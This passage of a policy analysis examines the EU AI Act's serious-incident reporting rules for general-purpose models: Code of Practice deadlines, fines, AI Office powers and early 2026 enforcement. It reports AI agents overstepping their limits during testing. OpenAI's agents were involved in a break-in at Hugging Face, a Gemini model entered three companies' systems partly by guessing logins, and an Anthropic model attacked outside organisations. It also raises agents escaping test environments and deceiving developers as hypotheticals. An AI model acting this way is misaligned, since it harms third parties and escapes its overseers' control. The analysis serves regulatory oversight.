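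The duty applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. The independent experts who led drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a voluntary rulebook for complying with the Act, assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to report. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to address this.

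### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) of the Act, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
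- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition of a serious incident is in some ways much broader than California's. One serious injury is enough, regardless of how the model contributed to it, so a chatbot whose medical advice put a user in intensive care could trigger a report. Property damage has to be serious but does not have to reach California's threshold of $1 billion.

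But almost everything on the list must already have happened before a developer has to report it. If an AI agent shut down a power grid and engineers restored it six hours later, the disruption might not count, because it was not irreversible. The developer would then have to report only if the blackout had also seriously harmed people, property or the environment. If an agent deceived its developer without hurting anyone, the deception might be reportable in California but would not meet the EU definition.

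Gomez and colleagues point out that the part on fundamental rights is a partial exception. If a model exposed thousands of medical records, the exposure could lead to a breach of data-protection law even if nobody misused the records.

Gomez and colleagues also argue that developers cannot easily test whether an event meets the definition. There is no agreed scale for when harm to health becomes serious. To apply the part on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation in EU law, work out what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. EU rules on computer failures at financial firms instead use numerical thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption, which are much harder to dispute than the word "serious".

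Small harms can also add up without triggering a report. Gomez and colleagues give the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which at its peak generated about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual deepfakes an hour. A developer that judged each image separately might decide that none was serious enough to report.

### Deadlines of two to fifteen days

The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines in its Safety and Security chapter.

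| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonably likely suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the developer does not have to be sure. Although the Code specifies where companies should look, it does not presume that they know what a careful company would have found out.

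The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of the model's role. It also covers the developer's response so far and its recommendations to the authorities. The developer can leave the root cause for later, but it must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

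Suppose a developer learns on March 2, 2027 that its model was involved in an attack on a bank. It reports the incident on March 7 and must send updates by April 4 and May 2. If it resolves the incident on May 10, the final report is due by July 9. Under a schedule like this, Cruise would have had to revisit its account of the San Francisco crash several times.

### Does stolen software count?

The five-day deadline is the most useful part of the Code and also the least certain. Read literally, it requires a developer to report a theft of its weights even if nobody has been hurt, a requirement that California's legislators decided against. But the deadline applies to serious incidents, and the Act's definitions override the Code's wording. A developer could argue that a theft is reportable only once it has led to one of the four harms. Others could reply that losing the weights is itself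 serious harm to the developer's property.

Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. The literal reading seems closer to what the drafters wanted, since they also asked readers to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. But a court may not adopt that reading, because the Commission can fine a developer only for breaking the Act, not the Code.

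Under the Code, developers include data on near misses in a report only if the near misses appear connected to a serious incident that happened. A developer with 80 near misses and no serious incident would not have to report any of them under these rules.

### Looking for incidents and keeping the evidence

Companies that sign the Code agree to look beyond their own systems for incidents. They must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other companies how to report problems to them or to the AI Office. This should catch incidents that automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

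These methods work best for models that customers already use, because the public can complain about a chatbot but can't see an agent escape from a test environment until the agent reaches somebody else's computer.

Signatories must keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years from the incident or from the date of the document, whichever is later. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that they have to start keeping records before anything goes wrong, because early evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time a developer notices an incident. Under the Code, companies must also record key decisions in their risk assessments. An investigator might use those records to learn why a developer judged an event not serious, though the Code does not specifically require a note on each unreported event.

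### What signing changes

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta still has to report serious incidents if it offers a systemic-risk model in the EU, because the duty comes from the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance without following the Code. Signatories gain a method that the Act recognizes, at least until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. However, the European Commission says in the Code that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

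The main practical difference is the deadline. If OpenAI reported a serious cyberattack on the twelfth day, it would have missed a deadline it had agreed to. If Meta did the same, the Commission would have to argue that twelve days was an "undue" delay. The Commission could point to the Code as a sign of what is feasible, and Meta could reply that it had never accepted the Code's deadlines.

The Code also says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, much as the FDA's rules do. act legal compares this to EU data-breach law, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts that the principle will hold in practice.

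### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act creates a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act classifies mainly by their use. Software that screens job applicants or sorts emergency patients can be high-risk even if the model inside it is fairly weak. Providers of these systems will report to national authorities, according to the European Commission's consultation notice *AI Act* (2025).

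Article 73 uses the same definition of a serious incident. Its deadlines are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. It has no five-day deadline for cyberattacks.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027 and to those built into regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

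Once both duties apply, a report under one can help expose a failure to report under the other. Suppose that in 2028 a hospital's triage software, built on a large developer's model, sends a patient with a heart attack home and the patient dies. The software company must tell the national authority within ten days. If the developer has signed the Code and knows that its model was involved, it must tell the AI Office, also within ten days. If only one company reports, officials can ask the other why it didn't, provided the national authority and the AI Office compare their files.

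The Commission has published more guidance on Article 73 than on Article 55. Its September 2025 draft guidance expressly left out the duty for systemic-risk models (European Commission, 2025). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* advises companies subject to both duties to align their procedures where they can. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for Article 55 reports (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*), which it said would make reports more consistent (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025). The form does little to help a developer that is unsure whether it must report.

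### A fine that grows with the company

Under Article 101 of the Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest mistake can lead to a fine if a careful company would have avoided it.

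The Commission can fine a developer for failing to report an incident, and also for refusing its requests for documents, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, withholding access to a model, or ignoring an order to fix a problem. A developer that hides an incident and then gives a false answer when officials ask about it commits an additional breach. The Act's penalty clause for these models does not provide for prison sentences or fines on individual managers.

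The table applies the earlier condition for deterring concealment to a developer that would lose $500 million by reporting an incident.

| Turnover in the preceding year | Maximum fine | Detection probability at which it deters concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Less than €500 million | €15 million | about 97% |
| $13 billion | $390 million | 56% |
| $40 billion | $1.2 billion | 29% |
| $400 billion | $12 billion | 4% |

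Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would come to $40 billion over a full year. The last row uses a turnover roughly the size of Alphabet's and assumes that the Commission could count the whole group's turnover. SB 53's fixed maximum penalty would require 99.8%.

In EU competition law, the "preceding" year is the one before the Commission's decision, not the one before the offense. If the Commission read the AI Act the same way, a slow investigation of a company growing as fast as OpenAI could end in a much larger fine.

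These percentages are optimistic because they assume the maximum fine. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate, weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and take into account the developer's commitments under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If a developer with $13 billion in turnover expected to pay a tenth of the maximum, the necessary detection probability would rise from 56% to about 93%.

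An honest report may also cost a developer more in Europe than in California, because the Commission can take a model off the market and California's Office of Emergency Services can't. A developer that expects an honest report to end European sales of its best model might lose far more than $500 million by reporting, and that higher cost would raise every figure in the table.

### What the AI Office can demand

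On July 20, 2026, the European Commission adopted detailed procedures for investigating developers of general-purpose models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, it can demand access to a model's ordinary programming interface, source code, or weights, or to the computers that run it. Officials can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer turn off logging that would show what they tested. If the Commission lacks the skills, it can appoint independent experts.

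EU officials' power to demand documents, which could include activity logs and staff messages, would be more useful for finding an unreported incident than testing the model. Tests show what a model can do but don't necessarily reveal past incidents. Unlike California's Attorney General, EU officials don't need to suspect a particular incident before they ask a developer for information.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. In other cases, it must give a developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine.

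The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. The Code lets companies discard incident records after five years. A developer could therefore hide an incident in 2027 and lawfully destroy its records in 2032, while the Commission could still fine it.

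Outsiders can also give the AI Office leads through its complaints tool, its confidential channel for whistleblowers, and its channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel* lists serious-incident reporting among the subjects those companies can complain about. A company whose product failed because of a faulty model may know about the failure as soon as the developer does, and it has less reason to hide it.

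### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 companies and that some of the requests dealt with copyright.

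By then, politicians had begun to complain about the Hugging Face break-in. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, said the EU had learned of it from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI, which says it learned of its agents' role from Hugging Face, announced that role on July 21. If the Code's five-day deadline applied, it expired by July 26 at the latest, so OpenAI could have reported on time even if the EU first learned of the break-in from a blog post.

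On September 11, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order". He said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A week later, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, partly by guessing login details (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

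In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had attacked three outside organizations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that month the requests concerned security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

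Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only asked for information and was still assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. These accounts describe a possible charge that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Nobody has publicly accused them of failing to report a serious incident, so the reporting duty remains untested.

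### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious defense because both incidents happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Lawyers Constantin cites think this puts the tests outside the Commission's authority.

The Commission has some good replies. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also gives its view that an exception for purely internal use does not extend to systemic-risk models. And the Code treats versions of a model with few or no safeguards as part of the same model.

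Whether the exemption applies may therefore depend largely on which models the companies were testing. It would be hard to call a model already sold in Europe a prototype just because the company had switched off its safeguards. The exemption fits a new, unreleased model much better. It makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, but it is harder to defend once an agent has broken into another company's computers.

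Even if the Commission wins this argument, it would still have to show that the break-in was a serious incident before fining OpenAI for not reporting it. Nobody died, and reading five datasets probably did no serious harm to property. The Commission's best argument might be that the datasets held personal information about people in Europe. The Commission has asked both companies whether their agents reached any organizations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc.

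### Thirty-six people

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 to enforce the whole Act. They also wanted the Commission to recruit faster and pay technical specialists more, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

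The Commission has partly answered this criticism by appointing a lead scientific adviser, and the Act lets it bring in outside experts. Those experts could help a good deal with testing models, but less with reading thousands of pages of answers from more than 30 companies and noticing that one had left something out. NHTSA had far more experience with cars than the AI Office has with AI agents, yet it had the evidence of Honda's omissions for years before acting on it.

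Political pressure could weaken enforcement too. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that, of the 20 jurisdictions they studied, only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. But they also cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers EU enforcement against leading developers politically fragile. A maximum fine of 3% will not much deter a developer that expects political pressure to keep it from being fined heavily, even if it thinks the AI Office would find out.
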